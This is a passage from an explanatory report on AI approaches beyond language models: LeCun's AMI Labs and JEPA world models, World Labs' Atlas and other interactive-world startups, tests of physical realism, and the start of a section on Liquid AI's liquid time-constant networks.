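At ECCV, LeCun granted that AI can write code, do mathematics and win mathematical olympiads. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks quickly, with little or no practice, and said that people often mistake accumulated knowledge and separate skills for it. That definition is reasonable, and researchers could test for intelligence in this sense by measuring how much practice a system needs. But under this definition, success in mathematics, which LeCun said in 2023 was beyond language models, is no longer strong evidence against his position. He still told the audience to stop working on generative models and large language models, and to work on joint embeddings and world models instead.

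### AMI Labs

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, the first five as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and the next seven as chief AI scientist, according to Introl's *World Models Race 2026*. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he was leaving, Dina reports. His new company is called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, which is also the French word for friend. It has its headquarters in Paris and chose New York, Montreal and Singapore for its other offices.

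LeCun is executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, runs the company day to day. LeBrun sold an earlier startup, Wit.ai, to Facebook, worked under LeCun at FAIR and then co-founded Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors.

AMI Labs initially sought €500 million from investors. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, reportedly the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial funding) in European history. The deal valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money and about $4.5 billion after it, so the investors received roughly 23% of the company. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, names five lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Temasek, Singapore's state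 investment company, also took part. Nvidia invested too, but it sells chips to the laboratories that LeCun says are on the wrong path, so its investment is better read as a hedge than as an endorsement of his views.

Nabla was an early partner. Its board supported LeBrun's move in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI's world models, according to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. Since LeBrun co-founded Nabla and LeCun had advised it, the agreement is weak evidence of demand from companies without such ties. According to LLMBase's *Yann LeCun AMI startup raises 1 billion for AI world models*, AMI Labs also plans to sell to manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers that hold large amounts of data, and LeCun has used an aircraft engine as an example. These are sensible first customers for his approach because he thinks language models handle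 data such as machine sensor readings badly.

By September, AMI Labs had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships but still had not said what it would sell. According to ClawBeat, world-model companies are secretive because they want to avoid attracting competitors. Even Physicl, which supplies them with data, knew little about what they would use it for.

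In June, the company had about a dozen employees and no product, according to Tech Times. Their salaries would use little of a billion dollars, so most of the money is presumably for hiring and computing power. LeCun was still publishing research in the autumn. On 29 October, he and Randall Balestriero, a longtime collaborator, posted a paper arguing that a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

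## Joint-embedding predictive architectures: how they work and what they have done

The planner that LeCun described in 2022 uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as its world model. AMI Labs has said little about its own systems, so most of the evidence comes from research that its staff and their collaborators did at Meta and at universities. Their JEPAs recognise motion in video very well and can guide a robot arm through short tasks, but small JEPAs trained in simulation often fail when something as minor as the background colour changes.

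### Predicting representations instead of pixels

To train a JEPA, software hides part of an input, such as several patches of a photograph or the next frame of a video. Training then repeats four steps:

1. An encoder turns the visible part, x, into a representation.
2. A target encoder turns the hidden part, y, into another representation.
3. A predictor takes the first representation, along with some information m about what is missing, and estimates the second.
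4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the target.

The loss is the distance between the two:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖,

where E is the encoder, Ē the target encoder and P the predictor. The extra information m can be the position of the missing patches or, in a model meant for planning, the action a robot took between two frames. I-JEPA, released in 2023, did this with still images. V-JEPA extended it to video by hiding regions of a clip across space and time, as the survey *World Models* (2026) recounts.

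*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) and AMI Labs both use leaves as an example of detail that a network can't predict. Suppose that a video frame has 65,536 pixels, that windblown leaves fill half of it, and that each leaf pixel is equally likely to be bright (1) or dark (0) in the next frame. A network that minimises squared error will predict 0.5 for every leaf pixel, which produces a grey blur. The error is 0.25 per leaf pixel, or 8,192 in total, and training can't remove it. If a ball covering 400 pixels crosses the same frame, predicting it in the wrong place adds at most 800, less than a tenth of the total error.

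Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random, but they still have to generate every leaf, which a JEPA can leave out. However, a JEPA may also leave out things that are hard to predict but important, such as which way a pedestrian will step.

### Collapse and its remedies

The JEPA loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders give every input the same list of numbers, the predictor can output that list every time with zero error, but the representation is useless. In a milder form, representations differ, but only along a few of the available dimensions. A network that has to reconstruct pixels is much less prone to collapse, because it can't recover a picture from a constant.

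LeCun's slides from April 2026, which French Tech Journal (2026) hosts, sort the remedies into distillation and information maximisation. I-JEPA and V-JEPA use distillation, in which the target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, its parameters θ̄ change to

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ,

where θ stands for the encoder's current parameters and τ is slightly below 1. If τ is 0.999, the target encoder averages the encoder over roughly the last 1,000 steps. The training algorithm also treats the target as fixed when it works out how to lower the loss, so it can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

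This usually works, but there is little theory behind it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. It adds that the training loss of recent JEPAs poorly predicts how useful the representation will be, so developers have to keep testing the model on labelled data.

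Information maximisation penalises collapse directly. VICReg, which LeCun developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, adds two penalties to the prediction error:

variance penalty = average over j of max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

covariance penalty = (1/d) × sum over i ≠ j of cᵢⱼ².

Here d is the length of the representation, sⱼ is the standard deviation of its j-th number across a batch of inputs, and cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the i-th and j-th numbers. If every input gets the same representation, all the standard deviations are zero and the variance penalty is at its maximum. The covariance penalty stops the encoder from filling the representation with copies of one number.

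Balestriero and LeCun show how an encoder can satisfy both penalties and still produce a degenerate representation. In their example, pairs of numbers lie on the two diagonals of a square, forming an X. Each number can follow a perfect bell curve, and the covariance can be zero, yet the second number is always plus or minus the first. The flaw shows up only in the projection onto a diagonal, where half of the points land at exactly zero.

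LeJEPA therefore tests many directions. Its regulariser, SIGReg, draws M random directions, projects a batch of N representations onto each and measures how far the projected values depart from a bell curve:

SIGReg = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_M) / M, with T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt.

For each direction, φ(t) is the average of e^(itu) over the projected values u. A bell curve with standard deviation 1 would give e^(−t²/2), and the weight w(t) shrinks as t moves away from zero. In a collapsed model, every u is the same, so φ(t) has size 1 everywhere. The penalty is large because e^(−t²/2) is only 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. By a classical theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution does too. Balestriero and LeCun recommend drawing 1,024 new directions at every step, though even 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

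The full loss has a single setting, λ, which they recommend putting at 0.05:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg.

LeJEPA trains its representations to follow a bell curve because, under certain assumptions, that distribution minimises the error of simple models later trained on them when those models' tasks aren't known in advance. It needs no slowly updated copy of the encoder. For images, it doesn't need a predictor network either, because one encoder processes several crops of a picture and training pulls their representations together.

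LeJEPA's main advantage is simplicity. It trained about 50 network designs on a ten-class set of photographs without special adjustments, and its loss correlated at about 85% with later accuracy. Its highest reported score on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition, was 79%. Assran and colleagues measured 86.1% for DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, but they used a stronger classifier, and DINOv2 had learned from far more images. LeJEPA's results are close to I-JEPA's. On eight other image collections, a LeJEPA model with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%, while an I-JEPA model twice that size, trained for three times as many passes over the data, averaged 78.5%. An improved I-JEPA reached 80.7%.

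### A proof about what LeJEPA learns

In late May 2026, LeCun's circle posted two preprints within days of each other, which Tech Times presented as the sharpest technical test of his approach so far. One asked whether a JEPA's representation matches the structure of the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, imagine a world with hidden variables z, such as an object's position and speed. An unknown process turns them into images, and LeJEPA sees only the images. From one moment to the next, each variable changes by

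z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive moments are. Klindt and colleagues proved that if the hidden variables follow independent bell curves, the loss is lowest only when the representation equals z up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits any representation into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between successive moments. With ρ at 0.9, that is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Since training rewards similarity between successive moments, a representation that distorts z scores worse. The result matters for planning because a rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the plan that ends closest to the goal in the representation also ends closest in the world. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proofs, although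 they assume some standard background results.

A second theorem shows that, within the class of worlds Klindt and colleagues studied, the first theorem's guarantee holds only for the bell curve. Many real variables don't follow that distribution. A door is open or shut, for example, and a joint can bend only so far. The researchers reply that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a bell curve, but they concede that this is an argument rather than evidence.

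In their own experiment, they trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, the representation explained up to 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the images came from an arm pursuing goals, the overall score never exceeded 50%. A JEPA may therefore learn more from a robot that moves at random than from one doing useful work, which would be a problem for a company that hopes to learn from its customers' industrial data. The theorems also cover only the encoder, not how actions change the world, which a planner has to predict.

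### Planning with a JEPA

A JEPA for planning has a predictor that takes an action as input. The software encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, then runs the predictor once for each action in a proposed sequence. LeCun's 2022 design added up costs over every step, but these systems score only the final state:

cost = ‖ẑ_end − z_g‖,

where ẑ_end is the predicted representation after the last action and z_g is the representation of the goal. To find a sequence with a low cost, they mostly use the cross-entropy method. It draws a few hundred sequences at random, keeps the best, draws new ones resembling those and repeats this several times. As in LeCun's design, the robot replans after the first action or first few.

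Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the most thorough test of this on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers that recorded the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, with no labels to distinguish them.

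The researchers tested this model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations, and Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they adapted to plan in the same way. Each task had ten trials per laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
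|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

The lead over Octo is impressive because Octo had learned from more than a million demonstrations. But the samples are small, so 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The arm also succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, although placing it requires grasping it first, so the percentages depend heavily on the set-up or on luck.

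V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, and Cosmos took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as a 15-fold advantage under comparable conditions. But V-JEPA 2-AC examined ten times as many action sequences for each choice, so it was about 150 times as fast per sequence. Measuring how much of that advantage comes from predicting representations would require a comparison with matched compute, because Cosmos has seven billion parameters and V-JEPA 2-AC has far fewer.

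Even 16 seconds per action is slow for a robot. Picking up and placing an object took 18 planned actions, or nearly five minutes of computation. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a paper on more efficient robot control, identifies this repeated search as a drawback of the approach.

People also did part of the planning. For each pick-and-place trial, the researchers gave the model separate pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished task. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three actions and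 a million of six.

V-JEPA 2's results are stronger on tasks that involve only watching video. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements, it scored 75.3%, while InternVideo2, the best rival video encoder in the comparison, scored 69.7% at the same resolution. Another test used kitchen videos and required predicting what a person would do one second later. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model, which has eight billion parameters.

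### Small world models and their brittleness

V-JEPA 2-AC relied on a frozen encoder. LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in March 2026, instead trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels and prevents collapse with SIGReg alone. It has 15 million parameters, and one graphics chip can train it in a few hours. Because it compresses each frame into 192 numbers, it can plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2. When the researchers trained a separate network to turn these numbers back into pictures, the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but sometimes had finer details wrong, such as the angle of the gripper.

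The second late-May preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), introduces a common test platform for world models. In Push-T, a simulation in which an agent pushes a block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92%, and PLDM, an earlier JEPA, 78%. A program that imitated expert examples succeeded 75% of the time. But in a 3D task with a robot arm and a cube, imitation succeeded 84% of the time and planning with LeWorldModel only 72%.

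The same preprint then changed the look of the Push-T scene without changing the task. This test used a different set-up, so its starting rates can't be compared with the figures above.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Block colour | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Block size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
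| Agent's shape | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

These failures are troubling because JEPAs are supposed to ignore irrelevant detail. But their training discards detail that is hard to predict, and irrelevant detail can be easy to predict. For example, a background that never changes colour is perfectly predictable, and a network that has seen only one background colour has had no reason to learn to ignore others. More varied training data might fix this, and V-JEPA 2's success in unfamiliar laboratories suggests that it helps. But DINO-WM was also brittle, even though its encoder had learned from about 124 million images.

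On the platform, a model's prediction error was also a poor guide to whether its plan would work, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Lowering the training loss may therefore not be enough to make a better planner.

### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and timing how long they look. Researchers can test a JEPA in a similar way by showing it possible and impossible versions of a scene and using its prediction error as a measure of surprise.

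Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that V-JEPA could often tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object fails to reappear from behind a screen. Models that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, were closer to chance. This supports LeCun's view that predicting representations helps a network learn how objects behave. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with more complex scenes. Most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while people were almost always right. What V-JEPA learned may not extend far beyond simple scenes.

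Maes and colleagues ran a version of this test on LeWorldModel in three simulations. The model's measured surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So the model tracks objects' positions more closely than their appearance. Detecting such a jump is an easy test, however, and a new background easily disrupted planning by the same kind of model.

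### Newer designs and remaining gaps

Several papers since the summer have tried to remove these limits. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), each action the JEPA considers is a whole learned skill instead of a small movement, so a long task needs fewer predictions. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the goal picture with a written instruction. A frozen text encoder turns the instruction into numbers, the model uses these to generate several possible goal representations, and the planner looks for actions that lead towards them. Other papers have applied JEPAs to new settings, including driving (*AD-E2E-JEPA*, 2026) and groups of cooperating agents (*MA-JEPA*, 2026).

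The usual predictor is also limited to a single prediction. If a pedestrian might step left or right, the predictor can average the two representations and match neither outcome, which is another form of the grey blur. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a variational JEPA that predicts a range of futures, but its developers had tested it only on toy problems.

As of early December 2026, no published JEPA appears to have guided a robot through a long, multi-stage task, such as clearing a table and loading a dishwasher, without people supplying the intermediate goals. No one has yet demonstrated LeCun's full design, with its several levels of prediction and learned costs. Some engineers use JEPAs as components of other systems. *Vision-Predictor-Action*, for example, cites a system that feeds a frozen JEPA's representations into a robot model that also handles language.

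JEPAs have not shown general language ability. V-JEPA 2 scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, but only after Assran and colleagues connected it to a large language model, which produced the answers. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) regard the lack of JEPA-style language models as a sign that such training objectives are hard to design for text. Their method adds a JEPA term to ordinary next-token training, so the model still writes one token at a time.

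## World Labs and other startups that generate interactive worlds

World Labs and a growing number of other startups generate worlds that a person or a robot's software can look around and move through. They generate all the visible detail, whereas AMI Labs wants its networks to discard it. The startups' world-generating models can turn one photograph into a scene that stays consistent from many angles. It is much less clear that objects in these scenes behave like real ones, which matters far more to robot makers than to film studios.

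### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Before World Labs, Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the photo collection that helped make deep learning possible. She now pursues spatial intelligence, which World Labs describes on its *Research & Insights* page as AI that perceives, reasons about and acts in 3D space. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark; eloquent but inexperienced, knowledgeable but ungrounded", a line that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted.

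Li argues that language is a lossy record of a three-dimensional world. For example, "The cup is behind the laptop" leaves out how far behind, which way the handle points and what a camera on the shelf would see. People fill in these details from experience, which a model trained only on text lacks. Li was still making this argument in September 2026, when she wrote in a post that "the universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*).

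LeCun objects mostly to how little data text contains, while Li objects to what it leaves out. She is right that text leaves out a lot, but the reply to LeCun also applies to her argument, because companies that make language models can train on video too. Google already builds both chatbots and interactive worlds.

### Building a scene out of splats

One way to make an interactive world is to build the whole scene before anyone enters it, as World Labs' Marble does. Marble opened to the public in November 2025. Users supply text, images or video and get back a world they can save, edit and download.

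Marble stores its worlds as Gaussian splats, a format that Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced in 2023. A splat is a soft-edged coloured blob floating in space, and a detailed scene may need millions of them. Each blob is densest at its centre μ and fades with distance:

density(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is a point in space and Σ is a small table of numbers that sets the blob's width and tilt. To draw a picture, software flattens every blob onto the image, sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

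c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …,

where c is a blob's colour and α is how opaque it is at that pixel. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 covers a blue one with an opacity of 0.5, red contributes 0.6 and blue 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from whatever lies behind them.

In the original method, software starts with many photographs of a real place and a rough set of blobs. It renders the blobs from each camera's position, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the blobs to shrink the difference. This can't show the back of a sofa that nobody photographed. A generative model can make up a plausible back. World Labs describes how Atlas, its newer model, gets from one picture to a full scene:

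1. Atlas generates views of the scene from new camera positions.
2. It estimates a depth map for each view.
3. Each pixel then becomes a point in space, at the camera's position plus the depth times the direction in which that pixel looks.
4. Atlas fills the remaining gaps and turns the points into splats.

After that, users can look around without running the neural network. An ordinary device can draw the splats quickly. The original format stores 59 numbers per splat, so a million splats take up about 236 megabytes before compression.

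Splats record only what a scene looks like, so a fridge made of splats has no weight and its door has no hinge. *Game Worlds on Tap* points out that an early World Labs system left physics and the player's character to external software. Marble can also export a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, which game engines and robot simulators use to work out collisions. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* describes Chisel, an editing tool that World Labs added to Marble.

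### Generating one frame at a time

The other way is to generate each video frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without storing a scene. *No Game Engine Required* describes an early example, Oasis, which the startup Decart built with the chip designer Etched. Oasis imitates the game Minecraft and responds to keystrokes and mouse movements without a game engine.

Most of these systems make each frame by diffusion. Atlas uses a form called rectified flow, in which training mixes a real frame x with random noise ε,

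xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε,

and teaches the network to predict the difference ε − x from the mixture and the earlier frames. To make a new frame, the software begins with pure noise, where t is 1, and subtracts the network's prediction a fraction at a time until t reaches 0. With four passes, each pass covers a quarter of the way. More passes give a better picture and a slower one.

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), about an earlier frame-by-frame model, calls such a network a "learned renderer". The network learned to render reflections and shadows from video, without hand-written rules.

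Training a model to respond to actions is harder, because most internet video has no record of button presses. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from 2024, inferred the actions from the video itself. One network took two successive frames of a platform game and chose one of eight codes. A second network predicted the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The codes helped the prediction only if they captured what the player had done, so they came to represent moves such as jumping or running left, and a person could then use them as buttons.

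Memory is the main weakness of this method. *RTFM* estimates that interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second needs more than 100,000 tokens a second. An hour would take more than 360 million, far too many for the network to attend to. Some models keep only a short window of recent frames. Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* presents a playable imitation of the shooter Quake II that keeps only the last 0.9 seconds, so an enemy who is off screen for longer may be gone when the player looks back. RTFM records the camera position of every frame and retrieves only the frames from near the current viewpoint. This keeps a room's furniture in place, but it doesn't work out what people or animals did while they were out of view.

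| | Stored 3D scene | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The layout is the same on every visit | The layout can drift as errors in one frame carry into the next |
| Memory | The file holds the whole scene | The model holds a limited number of frames |
| Editing | A user can move or delete parts and export them | A user changes the input images or prompt and generates again |
| Movement | The scene is static unless other software animates it | Water, smoke and characters can move |
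| Cost | Expensive to generate once, cheap to view | A powerful chip has to run for as long as anyone is watching |

The problem in the last row is serious for anyone who wants to sell frame-by-frame worlds to millions of players. It may ease as chips get cheaper and models get smaller. InSpatio has released an open-source frame model intended to run on consumer graphics chips.

### Atlas and its test results

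World Labs announced Atlas on September 1, 2026 and released it on November 12. It works frame by frame but can also output splats. According to a technical report World Labs published on December 8, Atlas has 14 billion parameters and a context of 128 views. Each view can have a camera position, a time or both, so showing a room from its doorway means generating one more view in the sequence. Atlas can produce up to a minute of 1440p video.

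In one of its two main tests, World Labs gave each model a single image and a camera path made of one to three movements, and outside raters chose the video that followed the path better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 75% of the time, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash 81% of the time and to Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. But Atlas received the path as exact coordinates, while the others got a description in words because they don't accept coordinates. The test shows that coordinates are a good way to steer a camera, but it provides little evidence about which model represents space best.

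The other test is more convincing. Models received a few images of a scene, along with the camera positions, and had to place every pixel in 3D. World Labs, which ran the rival models itself, reported that Atlas was off by an average of 2.5% of the distance to each point across seven datasets, compared with 2.9% for the best open-source specialist model. Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven, although its error on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, was only slightly lower than the next best model's (6.00% against 6.02%).

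Atlas learned most of this from flat images and video. World Labs then trained it on smaller datasets of depth data and found that the earlier training improved its 3D predictions. Ordinary pictures evidently contain some of the structure that Li says is missing from words.

On November 5 the company also put a real-time version online. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes it as a demo that streams up to 15 frames a second to a browser while the user steers. The demo needs a powerful cloud server and is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods". RTFM, a much smaller model, had run on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

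### SceniX and the sale to AMD

World Labs spent much of 2026 moving from film and games towards robots. On July 21 it announced that it had bought SceniX, and presented the deal as a step into robotics. A week later it published a method called real-to-sim-to-real, which captures a real place, rebuilds it as a simulation, trains a robot's control software there and transfers the trained software to a physical robot.

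On September 28 AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, all in stock. World Labs had raised about $1 billion from investors. Once the purchase closed, Li became an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Two of the other founders, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, still lead the team with her, according to World Labs (2026).

World Labs said it was selling to AMD because it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware". The two companies had worked together since 2025 on training and running models on AMD's chips. Oreskovic reports that Li wrote that without a focused hardware effort, AI "remains trapped in the digital world". For AMD, the purchase brings in researchers who can tell its engineers what future models will need from a chip. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, also gives this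 reason. The purchase also helps AMD compete with Nvidia, which has its own world models. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD*, describes Li as helping Su turn AMD into an AI platform company.

The price is weaker evidence for Li's thesis than it looks. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* shows that the chipmaker had already put money into the startup in two funding rounds, and Li calls Su a great friend. AMD also has a commercial interest in models that need so many chips. World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and weights in early 2027, which should let outsiders judge the model for themselves.

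### The other startups, and Google

Most of the other startups generate their worlds frame by frame. Decart, the maker of Oasis, raised $100 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Odyssey streams interactive video from cloud servers and responds within about 40 milliseconds, according to Rosebud, a company that makes game-building tools. Odyssey had raised $27 million by the end of 2024. Runway, best known for video software used in film, released a family of world models called GWM-1 in December 2025 and raised $315 million two months later.

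General Intuition, by contrast, uses clips from Medal, a service where gamers share recordings of their play, to train agents that see only the screen and choose the next button press. General Intuition raised about $134 million in October 2025.

Overworld, a much smaller startup in Rhode Island, is building game worlds, such as a spooky forest, that change as the player moves. Its founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctorate on language models and told O'Brien that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research". He said this in June 2026, and it looks strange in hindsight because language models began to settle famous problems in mathematics a few months later.

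All of these startups compete with Google DeepMind, which has far more computing power and, through YouTube, more video. *Game Worlds on Tap* describes Genie 2, from December 2024, as doing the work of both a graphics engine and a physics engine. It took keyboard input. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Peters, in *Google's new AI model creates video game worlds in real time*, lists real-time interaction and better memory as its main improvements. Google said that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes and that the model could recall what a place had looked like about a minute earlier. A startup with a good frame-by-frame model therefore has no obvious lead over a large laboratory. World Labs had a stronger case for a lead in worlds that users can download and keep.

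### Does a convincing world obey physics?

Neither of World Labs' main tests measured physics. A model can follow a camera path perfectly and place every wall correctly but still get the motion of a falling glass wrong. jcjohns (2026), a World Labs employee writing on Hacker News, placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator" in Li's scheme.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved, fell and collided according to exact laws. The generated speeds were almost perfect in cases like those in training. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, errors were about ten times larger or more, and neither bigger models nor more videos fixed that. In one test, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When the researchers showed the model a blue ball, it turned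 the ball into a square. The model had apparently matched the new case to the most similar training example, giving colour more weight than shape.

But more varied training data helped a great deal, so a generator trained on nearly every kind of scene may rarely need the underlying law. In more complicated scenes with several objects, 67% of the generated videos broke the laws of physics when the model had trained on six types of layout, and only 10% did when it had trained on 60.

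Physics-IQ, a test from Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), compared generated videos with footage of 66 real events, such as a domino run and a burning match going into water. The researchers filmed each event twice from three angles. Models received the beginning of a video and generated the next five seconds. A score of 100 meant that the generated video was as close to the real one as the two real takes were to each other. The best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real footage, so a realistic appearance was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

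Those scores are for models from 2024, and video generators have improved a lot since, so the scores aren't evidence against Atlas or Genie 3. The more lasting finding is that a video can look realistic while the objects in it behave incorrectly, so a pretty demo is no evidence of correct physics.

Better training also can't recover physical information that an image doesn't contain. A full carton of milk and an empty one may look identical, so no model can determine from a photograph which one a robot is about to lift. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told O'Brien that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physical contact between hand and cup. Cameras capture geometry and motion much better than contact.

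### Training robots in generated worlds

A robot maker can tolerate some physics errors in a generated world if practising there helps its robots perform better in the real one. Several experiments suggest that it can.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, fine-tuned a video generator on recordings of people steering a humanoid robot through pick-and-place tasks. They then generated videos of the robot doing other things, such as pouring, and estimated the movements each video would have required. Training on these generated examples raised the real robot's success rate at new behaviours from about 11% to 43%, and in unfamiliar surroundings from zero to about 29%.

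In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) let a robot's control software practise inside a frame-by-frame model, then trained the software on its successful attempts. The software's success rate rose from about 39% to 83%.

These are large gains, but both compare generated practice with no extra practice. In *SplatSim* (2024), Qureshi and colleagues made a harder comparison, against training on real data. They trained robots in simulations that used Gaussian splats for the images and an ordinary physics engine to move the objects. These robots succeeded at real tasks 86% of the time, compared with 97.5% for robots trained on real data, but simulated practice is far easier to produce in bulk.

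*SplatSim* also suggests getting around the physics problem by using a learned model for the appearance and conventional software for the forces. World Labs is heading in that direction. In its announcement of Atlas, the model helps build simulations from a few recordings, and developers can then vary the objects, the lighting and the robot's motion. However, the announcement doesn't include success rates for real robots, which a robot maker would want to see.

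## Liquid AI and the search for cheaper alternatives to the transformer

Liquid AI accepts predicting text one token at a time but believes the transformer is poorly suited to running on users' own devices. It believes most uses of AI need a small, fast and private model on the device. Its chief executive, Ramin Hasani, said in a statement that the company wants to "ship intelligence to the device" instead of sending every token to a data centre (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

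The case for running models on phones doesn't depend on replacing the transformer. Any model on a phone works without a network connection, keeps the user's data private and has no fee per token. The case against the transformer is mainly about memory. Attention stores a key and a value for every token the model has read, and this cache grows with the text. A data centre can add chips to hold it, but a phone has only a few gigabytes of memory, which the model must share with other apps.

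### Liquid time-constant networks

Liquid networks originated only partly at MIT. The company's four founders developed them with Radu Grosu of the Vienna University of Technology. Three founders worked at MIT, and the fourth, Mathias Lechner, was at a research institute in Austria. Austrian money also helped pay for a forerunner, *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018).

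Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, designed the network for data that arrive over time, such as sensor readings. Each artificial neuron has a state x, which changes according to

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A,

where I is the current input, f is a small neural network, and τ and A are constants that training sets. The first term pulls the state towards zero and the second pulls it towards A. In older networks of this kind, τ alone fixes how quickly a neuron forgets. Here the input changes the speed too, because the effective time constant is

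τ_eff = τ / (1 + τ f(x, I)).

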